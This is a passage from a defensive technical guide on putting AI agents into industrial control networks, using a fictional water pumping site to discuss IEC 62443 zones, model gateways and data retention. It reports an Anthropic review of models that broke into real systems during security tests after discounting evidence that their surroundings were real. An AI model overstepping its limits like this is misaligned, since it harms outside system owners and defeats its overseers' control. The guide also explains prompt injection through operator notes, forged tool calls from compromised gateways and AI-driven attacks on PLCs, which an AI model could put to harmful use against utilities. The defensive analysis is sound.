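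Part 3-2 doesn't prescribe a method for choosing a target security level. Some owners work from the gap between the unmitigated risk and the tolerable risk, while others pick the level whose definition matches the attacker they expect. An owner using the definitions might reason that few people with industrial skills would attack a small town's pumps, and set level 2 for every zone except the safety zone, which gets level 3.

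The target can also vary by heading within a zone. The pumping site has to run without its agent, so level 1 is enough for availability in the agent's zone. Controls on what the agent's account may do and what data it can send and receive should match the SCADA zone, at level 2 or higher.

The detailed assessment takes into account the limits in the PLC's program. Suppose pumping normally starts when the tank falls to 2 metres, and the PLC rejects any starting level below 1.5 metres, where the low-level alarm sounds. If the water falls by 20 centimetres an hour, the lowest starting level the agent could set would leave 7.5 hours of water in the tank instead of 10. The PLC also needs to enforce a minimum gap between the starting and stopping levels. Otherwise, the agent could choose levels that each look reasonable but are so close together that the pumps switch on and off every few minutes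 and wear out the motors.

### In the SCADA zone or in a zone of its own

This calculation holds only if the agent uses the tool as intended. An intruder who took over the computer running the tool server could try to reach other machines, and the number within reach depends on the zone.

Placing the agent in the SCADA zone is simpler because the owner needs no extra firewall and the agent has a short path to live data. But the boundary requirements apply only at the edge of a zone, so the intruder could try to attack the SCADA server, the operator screens and the historian without crossing a boundary. With a hosted model, the SCADA zone would also gain an internet connection, which would increase the exposure of every machine in the zone and go against the recommendation on externally connected devices.

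If the agent has its own zone, the owner can allow one connection from the tool server to the SCADA server and block the rest. Operators can cut that connection when the agent misbehaves without losing their screens and alarms. However, the owner has another firewall to buy, patch and monitor, and in a small utility one person may look after all of them. The extra network delay hardly matters because agents reply slowly.

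The separate zone does very little to stop a valid but harmful command. If the conduit allows changes to the pumping level, it lets through bad levels as well as good ones. Protection against such commands has to come from the PLC's limits and a short tool list, wherever the agent runs.

Some products restrict the choice of zone. The WinCC OA tool server, for example, runs inside the SCADA project, so the owner cannot move it out of the SCADA zone. The owner can still put the agent software in a separate zone, with a conduit to the tool server, and this separation is worthwhile if the model is hosted. Putting everything in the SCADA zone is reasonable only if the agent has a local model and no write access.

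### Documents, approval and the status of AI agents

The sixth step produces a written specification that records the boundary, assets, access points, data flows, target security level and responsible person or department for each zone and conduit. An agent needs entries that older equipment does not, such as its tools, its accounts and the version of its model. An update that adds a write tool changes what the agent can do to the plant through a conduit, even though the network drawing stays the same, so the owner should treat the update as a change to the conduit and assess the conduit again.

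The business case that NCSC recommends for every new OT connection usefully complements this specification. It records why the plant needs the connection, its benefits, the risk the organisation will accept, the impact of a compromise, any new dependence on outside services, and the senior person who owns the risk.

In the last step, managers accountable for the safety and reliability of the process have to approve the results. At the pumping site this means the head of water operations, even if the IT department bought the agent.

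Neither part of the standard mentions AI agents, which came into use after both were published. But an agent fits an existing category, because part 3-3 counts software processes as users, along with people and devices. From level 2 upwards, the system must identify and authenticate these processes and enforce their permissions. Level 4 adds dual approval, which requires two people to agree to actions that could seriously affect the industrial process.

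An agent that meets these requirements is still vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. Part 3-3 requires the system to check inputs that directly affect control, which would catch a tank level of 900 metres. No comparable check exists for an operator's note, because any sentence is valid text. Owners can use the standard to limit what an agent can reach, but they have to assess for themselves how its behaviour could change.

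### Attackers' skills and resources in 2026

The security level definitions assume that an attacker's skills and resources rise together. They pair few resources with generic skills, and knowledge of industrial control with at least moderate resources. Three sets of tests from 2026 give reason to doubt that assumption.

Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, had frontier models attack an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant in its Virginia laboratory. According to Pogorelec, the copy had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform and a robot arm, arranged in layered zones like those of a working factory. The operators gave the models the subnet boundaries but no engineering documents or OT guidance. The models met all eight objectives, the last of which was to take control of the robot arm and move it. In one run, a model went from the perimeter to the control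 zone in just over 16 minutes. A human had to approve any physical action.

Firewalls and segmentation slowed the models down, and some individual defences worked. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. The score counts objectives, so it doesn't measure the success rate of individual attempts. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in this area, since ExecutiveBiz reports that it has launched a product that uses decoys to divert attackers' AI from real systems.

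In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the last part of an attack separately. They connected four commercial PLCs to simulated processes and gave each agent network access to one PLC, a description of the process and a harmful objective. The agents had to work out the PLC's protocol and find the values that mattered. Across five model families, agents produced and sustained the harmful condition in 75 of 240 episodes (31.3%). At least one attack succeeded against each combination of PLC and process, and the average episode took about half an hour.

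In 98 of the failed episodes, the agent never obtained a valid reading from the PLC. In another 62, it changed a value that affected the process but could not sustain the harmful condition. Among all episodes in which the agent made such a change, the success rate rose from 44.2% to 64.0% when the agents received more detailed information about the process.

At the pumping site, the agent's tool server already has a working connection to the plant, readable tag names and live readings. An intruder who gained control of the server would get past the obstacle that stopped 98 of the episodes and would also have the feedback that improved the odds later. An owner should treat the data an agent can read as help to an attacker, even if the agent has no write tools.

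The most difficult of the three tests involved no industrial equipment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional research company, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost as $168 and its median time as 15.4 hours.

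AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond, some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked recent patches. A router error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Zorz reports that AISI also cautioned that a network without cloud services is unusual for an organisation today. In a plant, though, late patches and locally run servers are normal, and a small water utility may well have nobody watching its network at night.

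AISI had already seen a model have some success against industrial equipment in an easier setting. AISI states in its trends report that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* identifies Cooling Tower as an industrial control range. AISI describes its ranges of that period as small and undefended.

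Together the tests show that an attacker can now get skills specific to industrial control from a model for a few hundred dollars. Such an attacker has the resources and motivation of level 2 but the skills of level 3. The pumping site's owner chose level 2 assuming that few people with industrial skills would take an interest in the site. That reasoning no longer works, because someone with no such skills and only a passing interest can now use a model that has them.

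There are good arguments against going further than this. Public versions of the strongest models have safeguards that the tests removed. The models also still have limits. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of its "Hard" challenges and none of its "Elite" ones. In Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC reports more AI-assisted attacks since September but adds that none of the weaknesses involved are new. The same article weakens the argument about safeguards, because it reports that the attackers are using cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

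There is less evidence from real OT attacks. Pogorelec cites a May report by Dragos, an industrial security company, on an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations. The attacker's commercial AI tools, mostly Claude, mapped the networks and identified a water-system interface as a route towards OT. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) states that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. For a plant, the most practical change is to set security level targets by consequence and exposure, and give less weight to guesses about who might attack. At the pumping site, this would raise the target for restricted data flow from level 2 to level 3 in the control, SCADA and agent zones. The boundaries would then need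 to support island mode and fail closed, and both measures work however the attacker acquired the necessary skills. But if an intruder can cross a plant in 16 minutes, the operator on duty needs authority to isolate the site without first finding a manager.

### An agent that misjudges its zone

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker by acting on real equipment that it mistakes for a test system. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

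Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, and that most of the break-ins, including Anthropic's, used basic methods such as exposed credentials.

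These models were told to attack, so we can't use the incidents to estimate how often a maintenance agent would make the same mistake. But plants do have test systems that look like the real ones. Suppose an engineer at the pumping site copies the SCADA project to a test server and asks the agent to check what happens when both pumps stop. The copied project still contains the address of the real pump PLC. The agent's instructions describe a test and the tag names are identical, so the agent sends the stop command to the working pumps without noticing the error.

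A model might detect that the tank level is changing in a way no simulation would produce, but Anthropic's cases show that it may carry on anyway. A sentence in the agent's instructions that names its zone is therefore a weak safeguard. The test server should be in its own zone, with different passwords and no route to the working PLCs. Then the stop command fails even if the people involved and the model all misidentify the agent's zone. The owner should also try a harmless connection from the test zone to the real one before the agent starts work, because in Anthropic's cases the testers believed the isolation was in place.

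### Checks on every connection

Zones concentrate protection at their boundaries, and machines inside a zone often trust each other. Zero trust instead checks identity and permission for each connection, wherever it comes from. CISA issued a guide to zero trust for OT in April 2026. The US Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology* describes the approach as a move from trusted networks, actors and devices to continuous authentication and detailed access rules.

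The router error in Zero Energy illustrates the argument for stronger checks on connections. According to Zorz, the error let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines. A server that trusts internal addresses would not block these connections. However, Zero Energy already had signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators, and the models still succeeded. Stronger checks would remove some attack routes but would not make the network secure.

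Many plants can't apply such checks everywhere. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues point out that much of the older grid equipment does not support standard digital certificates. Even where it does, renewing a certificate or withdrawing a compromised one may require a trip to a remote site, and they call consistent identity checking an unsolved operational problem. The checks can also interfere with control. If the hilltop PLC's certificate expires on a Sunday night, a strict system would reject the operator's command to close the valve. Emergency commands need a path that does not depend on a certificate or a central login server.

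NCSC recommends placing an up-to-date component in front of old devices, such as a gateway that inspects traffic before it reaches them. It regards segmentation around obsolete equipment as a temporary measure and wants owners to set a timetable for replacement. It also suggests enabling connections only when someone needs them. The agent is a good place to start with this because, as new software, it can handle certificates that older equipment cannot. The pumping site could keep the agent's write access off and let an operator enable it for ten minutes at a time.

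A gateway needs careful treatment because it can hold access to many devices. Pogorelec reports that in Booz Allen's test, a model found one SCADA gateway with open, authenticated sessions to 14 devices across both of the plant's process cells, so control of the gateway gave access to all of them. Checking each new connection would not have helped, because the gateway had made its connections legitimately before the attack. A tool server that stays logged in to both of the pumping site's PLCs has the same weakness on a smaller scale, so it should check permission for every command and close idle sessions.

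## How an outbound connection to a model lets outside decisions in

An owner who installs an agent with a hosted model can usually keep the firewall closed to incoming connections, because the agent's software opens the connection itself. Suppliers call this arrangement "outbound only", which describes which side starts the connection. Information still travels both ways, since the agent sends a question out and acts on the answer that comes back.

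### One exchange at the pumping site

Suppose the agent at the pumping site has its own zone, a tool that changes the level at which pumping starts, and an instruction to check the tank every minute. Its traffic to the model provider passes through a proxy, a server in the DMZ that relays web connections for other machines. At 4:30 one afternoon, the tank is at 2.3 metres. Pumping normally starts at 2 metres.

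The agent's software asks the proxy to connect it to the provider's host name. The firewalls on either side of the DMZ have rules that allow this, and each adds an entry to its table of open connections. The software and the provider's server then agree on encryption keys using TLS, the protocol that secures web pages. From then on, the proxy relays data it cannot read. The software sends the context, including the tank readings and the list of tools.

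A few seconds later the reply reaches the outer firewall, which admits it even though the site has no rule that lets the provider connect inwards. Under stateful filtering, which NCSC describes in its January 2026 guidance, the firewall tracks each connection and admits return traffic for a request it has already authorised. Office firewalls let people load web pages in the same way.

The reply contains a tool call that sets a new starting level of 2.5 metres. The agent's software passes the call to the tool server, which writes the value to a tag on the SCADA server. The SCADA server sends the value to the pump PLC, which accepts it because it is within the permitted range. The tank is already below that level, so the pumps start.

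This may have been a good decision, with the evening peak approaching. But a model in the provider's data centre made it, and none of the devices along the route had enough information to question it:

| Device | What it can read | What it cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls around the DMZ | Addresses, ports, times, volume of encrypted data | The tool call |
| Proxy that does not decrypt | The same, plus the provider's host name | The tool call |
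| SCADA server | A write from the tool server's account, with the tag and value | The reply that led to the write |
| Pump PLC | A write from the SCADA server, with the memory address and value | Whether an operator or the agent chose the value |

The volume and timing of encrypted traffic reveal some information. A firewall log would show, for example, that the agent had started calling its model ten times a minute. It would not show what any reply said, because a reply that sets the level to 1.5 metres is exactly as long as one that sets it to 2.5.

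### Who connects, where data flows and who decides

Firewall rules mostly control who may open a connection. Two other things matter for an agent: where the data flows once the connection is open, and who influences whose actions. The three often point in different directions, as they do for several connections a water utility might have:

| Connection | Opened from | Main flow of data | Who influences whom |
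|---|---|---|---|
| Historian copy sent through a data diode | Inside | Outwards | The plant's data influences office staff |
| Download of a software update | Inside | Inwards | The software supplier influences the plant |
| Contractor's remote login | Outside | Both ways | The contractor influences the plant |
| Request to a hosted model | Inside | Mostly outwards | The provider's reply influences the plant |

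The last row is the least intuitive. A tool call can start a pump with only a tool's name and a number, while the request it answers may carry hours of readings and be a thousand times longer. A chart of traffic volume would therefore make the agent look like a monitoring system.

A small graph of the site shows the difference. Arrows in the upper line run from the machine that opens a connection to the one that accepts it, and arrows in the lower line run from the party that makes a decision to the one that acts on it.

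```
Connections:
model provider <-- agent --> tool server --> SCADA server --> pump PLC

Influence:
model provider --> agent --> tool server --> SCADA server --> pump PLC
```

The two lines differ only in the direction of the arrow between the provider and the agent. In the upper line, no arrow starts at the provider, so the provider cannot open a connection to anything on the site. In the lower line, an unbroken path runs from the provider to the pump PLC. A rule that blocks inbound connections removes any arrow in the upper line that starts outside the plant. The agent's design has no such arrow, so the rule does not change the path of influence from the provider to the PLC.

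The owner can break that path by removing any one arrow from the lower line. A local model removes the provider from the path, and a tool server without write tools cannot pass on a command. If the agent only recommends a level and an operator types it in, the provider's text still influences the plant, but the operator can refuse the recommendation.

The agent also uses this path constantly. If it calls its model once a minute, it accepts 1,440 outside replies a day, or 4,320 if each check takes three passes. An operator would need 12 hours to review 1,440 replies at 30 seconds each. If one reply in 10,000 contained a harmful tool call, the site would receive about one a week at that rate. The owner can reduce the number of replies by having ordinary software monitor the tank and call the model only when something changes. With 20 alarms a day and three passes for each, the agent would accept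 60 replies a day.

### What blocking inbound connections does achieve

NCSC asks that every connection with an OT network start from inside it, so that the plant exposes no open ports to outsiders. According to IIoT World, attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026. They reached internet-facing PLCs and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, and operators could no longer monitor and control the equipment. A firewall that refused inbound connections would have prevented those attackers from connecting directly to a PLC behind it.

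For an agent, the same rule means that only outsiders who can shape a reply can try to influence the plant, rather than anyone on the internet. This is a large improvement, so owners should keep the rule.

Some products satisfy a rule against inbound connections but still let outsiders choose when to make a request. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes a small program that runs inside a private network with access to a tool server there. The program connects out to OpenAI, collects any waiting requests, forwards them to the tool server and sends back the results. ChatGPT and other OpenAI products can then use the tool server even though the network has no open inbound port. The agent loop can therefore run on the provider's computers without the tool server having a public address.

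Anthropic offers companies a similar tunnel as a research preview and suggests using it for internal knowledge bases, ticketing systems and data services. One program in the customer's network opens a connection and keeps it open, and Claude's requests travel inwards over it. A second program forwards them, by default only to private network addresses. That check is sensible for an office, but PLCs and SCADA servers normally have private addresses too, so in a plant the protection depends on which tool servers the owner lists.

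A tunnel lets users or agents outside the plant send requests in whenever they choose, whereas with an ordinary model API, the plant's software starts every exchange and can stop asking. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend pushing data out of the OT network for AI systems to use, without giving those systems persistent access into it. A tunnel to a tool server on the SCADA network gives them that access, even though a scan from the internet would find no open ports.

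The same can happen on an engineer's laptop. Anthropic's Remote Control feature lets someone continue a Claude Code session from a phone or another computer. The laptop makes only outbound requests and polls for its instructions. If it is connected to the control network, a person at home can direct an agent on that network without using the jump server. Administrators can disable the feature, or they can require an enrolled device and a sign-in less than 18 hours old, though this requirement is off by default.

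Malware can also use a permitted connection to a model provider. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes an intrusion that its investigators found in July 2025. The attackers used the API to store commands, which their malware fetched and ran. This did not require a model to malfunction. A firewall rule that allows the provider's address would have let this traffic through. At the pumping site, the rule should therefore apply only to the computer that runs the agent's software, so that malware on the historian cannot use it.

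### Who can shape a reply

The model provider has the most direct influence. It trains the model, decides when to replace it and operates the computers that produce each reply. Even a well-intentioned provider can release a version that handles pumping levels worse than the last one. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that companies based abroad may have to obey their own government's directions, even against a customer's interests.

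Some replies depend on material that the provider collects while handling the request. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, most tools run on the customer's computers, but web search and a few others run on Anthropic's. One request can lead to several searches before the model replies. Someone who writes a web page can therefore influence an agent on a network that blocks web browsing. The tools that run on Anthropic's computers work only if the customer's software enables them in the request, and an agent that adjusts pumps has little need for them.

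A gateway between the plant and the provider has almost as much influence as the provider. Companies use gateways to share one account among many users, control spending and switch between models. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that such a gateway ends the customer's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider, so it holds every request and reply as readable text. The agent cannot tell whether it received the provider's reply or a substitute. A dishonest gateway can also make changes only when a particular tool name or keyword appears, so a tester who sends other requests would find nothing wrong.

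Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid gateways and 400 free ones. Nine of them, about 2%, injected malicious code into replies, and two of the gateways changed their behaviour to avoid detection. The researchers bought the paid ones through online marketplaces such as Taobao and collected the free ones from public communities, so the 2% rate does not apply to established cloud companies. The result is a good reason not to use discount resellers in a plant.

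The other finding, which applies more widely, is that no provider enforces a cryptographic check that a reply has arrived unchanged from the model. TLS protects the reply on its way to and from the gateway, but not inside it.

An attacker can also take control of a well-run gateway. The Hacker News (2026) reported on weaknesses in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, and on a demonstration by the security company Obsidian. With control of the gateway, Obsidian replaced a model's reply to Claude Code with a forged tool call. It also rewrote the information used for a safety check, so the action appeared approved. Having a second model approve each write gives a plant little protection against this kind of attack if both models' traffic goes through the same gateway. The approval has to come from a person or program whose answer does not pass through that gateway.

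Stolen credentials vary in what they allow. Someone who copies the pumping site's API key can run up its bill, but the key alone does not usually let them alter replies to the site's own requests. If the account stores instructions or files that the agent uses, they may be able to change those. A stolen administrator's password for the gateway is worse, because its holder could redirect all the traffic. With a tunnel, a stolen login to the provider's service may be enough to call the plant's tools directly, unless the tool server requires its own login.

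Liu and colleagues also set up poorly secured decoy gateways to see who would use them. The traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running in a mode that does not ask for approval. Whoever controlled the gateways could have sent the agent commands.

The last group is anyone who wrote text in the model's context, such as an operator's note or a work order. They need no access to the provider, the gateway or the account.

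### Inspecting the encrypted traffic

An owner can make the proxy decrypt the traffic. The proxy then opens a separate encrypted session to the provider and presents its own certificate to the agent's software, which must accept certificates that the owner's organisation issues. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend inspecting both prompts and outputs.

Once the proxy can read the text, it can record each tool call and block any that names a forbidden tool. It can also check that a request uses the site's own API key, which would stop malware that uses a different key. NCSC recommends checking messages against a description of known good ones, so that the device passes only those that match. This description is easy to write for the pumping level, which needs only one tool name and one number between 1.5 and 3. It is much harder to write for a tool that accepts a database query or code. NCSC also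 advises decoding nested content before checking it, since a field that looks harmless may contain something else in encoded form.

But a proxy that decrypts traffic, like the gateway that Xie and colleagues describe, holds the plant's data and the API key in readable form, and anyone who controls it can rewrite a tool call. NCSC warns that any device handling decrypted traffic is in a position of significant trust. The owner has to patch the proxy quickly, restrict who can administer it and protect its signing key, because a thief with that key could impersonate the provider to the agent.

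Xie and colleagues propose a way to reduce the trust a gateway needs. In their design, the part of the gateway that handles readable text runs in a hardware enclave, an isolated area of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. A program on the customer's side checks which code the enclave is running before sending anything. The trusted code is 851 lines long and adds about six milliseconds to each request. In their tests, the design blocked all four attacks, including the delayed kind. It assumes an honest provider and a well-behaved model, so it would deliver a bad decision unchanged.

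For a small site, the tool server is a better place to check calls than the proxy. It already receives each call in readable form, so checking there creates no new point where someone could read the traffic. It also covers calls that come from a local model or through a tunnel. Decryption at the proxy is worthwhile mainly when the owner needs to know what else is using the permitted connection, and on a computer that runs only the agent, very little else should be using it.

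### Why a data diode stops a model API

NCSC asks for connections that start inside the network and, where possible, traffic that only flows outwards, because one-way traffic keeps OT systems independent of outside influence. A connection to a hosted model meets the first request but not the second, since the model's replies come back in. NCSC presents its principles as goals rather than minimum requirements, so this does not prohibit an agent, but an owner cannot cite the guidance's support for outbound connections as approval of a model API.

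An API call cannot get through a data diode. Before the agent's software can send its request, the provider's server has to acknowledge the connection and then, for TLS, send its certificate. A diode that points outwards blocks both messages, so the call fails. Waterfall Security's *13 Ways to Break a Firewall* (2025) notes more generally that practically all internet protocols send queries in one direction and receive answers in the other.

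Diode products export data over a one-way link by placing a computer on each side. The inner computer accepts data from the plant and sends it through the diode, and the outer one opens a new connection to the destination. This works for copying a historian, which needs no reply. A request to a model API would reach the provider, but the reply would stop at the outer computer. People outside the plant could read it there, but the agent inside would never receive it.

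Adding a second diode that points inwards would let the reply through. NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern" when software on the trusted side handles the incoming content and coordinates the two flows, and it names APIs as the typical reason for building it. Although each diode is still one-way, the pair forms a loop. The trusted-side software has to interpret whatever comes in, so an outside attacker could exploit a flaw in it. With an agent, the software would deliver the tool call even if it had no flaws.

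Ginter, in *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, agrees with NCSC and compares these round trips to the loops through which attackers control malware. He works for Waterfall Security, which sells one-way gateways. Owl Cyber Defense's *ReCon* takes the opposite position and argues for a product that uses diode hardware for two-way communication. Owl says some customers cannot manage with one-way traffic because they need remote control, remote support or a replica of a SCADA system.

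Both companies have something to sell, but Owl is right that the need exists. Paired hardware can keep out traffic unrelated to the permitted exchange, but for a model API, the permitted exchange is the source of the risk. Buying two diodes to connect an agent to its model does not remove the path of influence from the graph.

NCSC prefers a cross-domain solution for risky two-way traffic. This combines several controls for one specific data flow and, for untrusted content, checks at least the structure of each message in hardware. The check can achieve more when messages are simple. Ginter contrasts a cloud AI that writes encrypted Modbus commands to many PLCs with one that sends a short file to a production system. The file might specify a temperature as 73% of the way up the safe range rather than in degrees. The system inside the plant calculates the actual setting, so any valid file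 is safe.

The pumping site could limit its agent's commands to "low", "normal" and "high", with the three levels stored in the PLC. Anyone who influenced the model's reply could then choose only among three acceptable levels. They could still pick the wrong one, or switch back and forth unless the PLC enforced a minimum wait between changes. Ginter concedes that most owners must use the protocols their suppliers provide, and few products offer anything this narrow.

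### Cloud SCADA, updates and vendor monitoring

Plants accepted outside influence long before they had agents. Cloud SCADA runs the operators' software in a data centre and sends their commands to the plant. Update services deliver new programs over connections that the plant opens. Equipment makers monitor turbines and pumps remotely and tell the owner what to change.

The objection is largely correct about network paths. All these services can pass through a firewall that blocks inbound connections, and some give outsiders more power than an agent would have. A malicious update could replace the tool server or remove the limits in a controller, while an agent can only call the tools on its list. An agent that can choose one of three pumping levels poses less risk than a cloud SCADA account with full operator rights.

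Some practitioners reject the older services too. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of course notes, treats any command from the cloud to a control system as unacceptable. By that standard, an owner should allow at most monitoring that only sends data out, which excludes both cloud SCADA and a hosted agent with write access. CISA and ASD's ACSC accept some AI control with a human in the loop, but they warn that adding AI to cloud SCADA may bring further security risks and delays.

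The comparison is weaker for how each service arrives at a command. In cloud SCADA, an operator presses a button and fixed code turns the press into a specific command. Engineers can test each button before the system goes live, and an operator's note won't change what it does. With an agent, as Anthropic explains, the model chooses which tool to call based on the conversation, which can include such a note. An agent with ten tools that makes three calls has 1,000 possible sequences, before counting the values it might enter. Testing every tool would still cover only a few of the ways a model might combine them.

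A supplier's update differs from a model's reply because it stays the same after release. Many customers receive the same file, and an owner can verify its signature, try it on a test bench and install it during a planned outage. A model's reply is generated once, for one site, and the agent normally acts on it within seconds. Testing yesterday's replies gives limited assurance about today's, since developers usually build some randomness into a model's output. Signing each reply would prove where it came from and help against a dishonest gateway, but it would not show that 2.5 metres was a sensible level.

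Vendor monitoring is the closest match for an agent without write tools. In both cases, data goes out, advice comes back, and someone at the plant decides what to do with it. An owner who already trusts a pump manufacturer's advice on this basis has a sound precedent for an agent that explains alarms. The precedent no longer applies if the owner later adds a write tool, because the advice then becomes a command.

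## Plant data sent to a model provider and dependence on a remote service

Using a hosted model has two drawbacks, even for an agent that only explains alarms and never gives a harmful answer. The provider receives data about the plant, and the staff come to rely on a service that the plant's owner does not run.

### What one request can contain

Suppose a pump at the pumping site trips at three in the morning and the operator asks the agent why. By the last pass, the agent's software might send all of this to the provider in a single request:

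| Part of the request | Fictional example | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | "Set pump start level, 1.5 to 3 metres" | What the agent can change, and the limits |
| Tag names | WELL_P2_RUN, TANK_LEVEL | What equipment the site has and how its software labels it |
| Readings | Tank level for every minute of the past day | The town's demand, and when the tank is lowest |
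| Alarm history | Times of each alarm and of the operator's response | How long alarms go unanswered at night |
| Control logic | The part of the PLC program that trips the motor | Which conditions stop the pump |
| Error message | "No reply from 10.20.1.15" | The pump PLC's network address |
| Operator's note | "Rang the contractor, he'll log in at six" | A supplier's remote access and its timing |

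The network address reached the provider because the tool server put it in an error message, even though the operator had not asked for it. An owner who reviews only the data the agent is meant to send would therefore miss the address.

CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish engineering configuration data from process data. Configuration data, such as network diagrams and control logic, stays useful to attackers because a plant may run the same program for years. Process data, such as pressures and flow rates, goes out of date quickly, but the agencies warn that a model trained on it may retain it in statistical form for much longer.

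Process data can also reveal operators' habits. A month of alarm response times shows when nobody is watching, and that pattern may not change for years. An owner therefore can't treat all process data as harmless just because a single tank reading is useless a day later.

The agencies advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially externally hosted ones. The tool server can easily withhold much of this data. It can replace tag names with plain labels, remove addresses from error messages and return a summary such as "the level fell steadily from two o'clock" instead of 1,440 readings. Control logic is harder to disguise, because an explanation of the trip depends on the exact conditions in the program. To get that explanation, the owner has to accept the disclosure, ask an engineer or use a local model.

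### Retention and training

OpenAI does not train its models on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic makes a similar commitment in *API and data retention* for the data it retains. An owner who uses either API on these terms has little reason to worry that tank levels will end up in a future model, but the provider's storage of the data is a larger concern.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also gives 30 days as the standard limit for API inputs and outputs, with exceptions for legal duties and enforcement of its usage policy. Under a 30-day limit, an agent that calls its model once a minute would have up to 43,200 exchanges in storage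 at any time, and one that makes 60 calls a day would have up to 1,800.

Some features keep data for longer. OpenAI stores uploaded files, searchable document collections and the saved state of agents that run on its computers until the customer deletes them. An engineer might upload the site's network drawings so that the agent can search them. These drawings stay useful to an attacker longer than other plant data, and OpenAI would also keep them the longest. Anthropic's 30-day limit also doesn't cover its file storage.

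Both companies offer zero data retention to approved customers, which means they generally do not store prompts and replies after processing a request. Anthropic makes exceptions for legal compliance and combating misuse, and it still keeps the results from its safety classifiers, programs that flag possible violations.

A zero-retention arrangement may not cover the model an owner wants. Anthropic requires customers with zero retention to turn retention on for certain designated models, but only in the workspaces that use them. It deletes the retained data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the data or the law requires keeping it. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, with written notice. In some of these cases, its staff may review content that classifiers flag.

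OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains why providers want to retain customer data: some misuse can be detected only by examining several requests together. OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, keeps the content in storage that the customer controls. Automated checks examine related requests there and report only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI. This suits plant data better than retention by the provider, but a small water utility may struggle to set up the storage and meet the other technical requirements.

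These exceptions matter more to a utility than to most offices. Asking what happens when both pumps stop is ordinary maintenance work, but a classifier could flag the question as attack planning. The requests that a provider keeps longest may therefore include those that describe the plant's weak points.

### Where the provider stores and processes data

A provider may store a customer's data in one region and run the model in another. OpenAI lists ten regions where customers can have their content stored, but it offers processing in only three of them (the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates). If the pumping site were in Britain and its owner chose the UK region, OpenAI would store content there but could process and temporarily store it elsewhere. OpenAI charges 10% more for data residency on eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

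OpenAI's regional setting also excludes "system data", which includes billing records, usage statistics and the schemas that customers use to specify the format of a reply. A developer might list the plant's tag names in such a schema to stop the model from inventing one. Those names could then leave the region even though the readings stay in it. Using plain labels instead of the tag names avoids this problem too.

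Other companies may also handle the text. For its US and European addresses, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests within the region. If the agent uses a third party's tool server, that party's retention terms apply to whatever the server receives.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a data usage policy that covers location, communication paths, encryption and storage. They also advise owners to log the AI system's inputs and outputs and to track outgoing data by machine and user. If the provider were breached, the pumping site could use this log to find out what it had disclosed. But the log contains the same tag names and control logic as the requests, so it needs as much protection as the engineering workstation.

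### When the model stops answering or changes

A failure has different effects on an agent that gives advice and one that adjusts settings:

| Event | Agent that only advises | Agent that adjusts settings |
|---|---|---|
| The site's internet link fails | Explanations stop, but screens and alarms still work | The last setting stays in the PLC |
| The provider has an outage | The same, at every site that uses the provider | The same, and a second internet link does not help |
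| The provider withdraws the model version | Answers stop until the owner switches to another version | Adjustments stop until the owner has tested another version |
| The model version changes silently | The quality of advice changes | The same readings lead to different settings, with no error |
| The account reaches its usage limit | Answers arrive late or not at all | Commands arrive late and may rely on old readings |

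Operators usually notice when an advisory agent fails, because they ask a question and get no answer. But when an agent that changes settings loses its connection, its last setting stays in force. Suppose the pumping site's agent lowers the starting level to 1.5 metres during the evening, when electricity is expensive, and plans to restore it to 2 metres at ten o'clock. If the link fails at nine, the level stays at 1.5 metres all night, and the town begins the morning with less water in reserve.

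The remedy is to make the agent's settings expire. The PLC could return to the normal setting of 2 metres unless the agent renews its choice every 30 minutes. The agent should also send related changes in one command, because a failure between two calls could leave a new starting level paired with an old stopping level.

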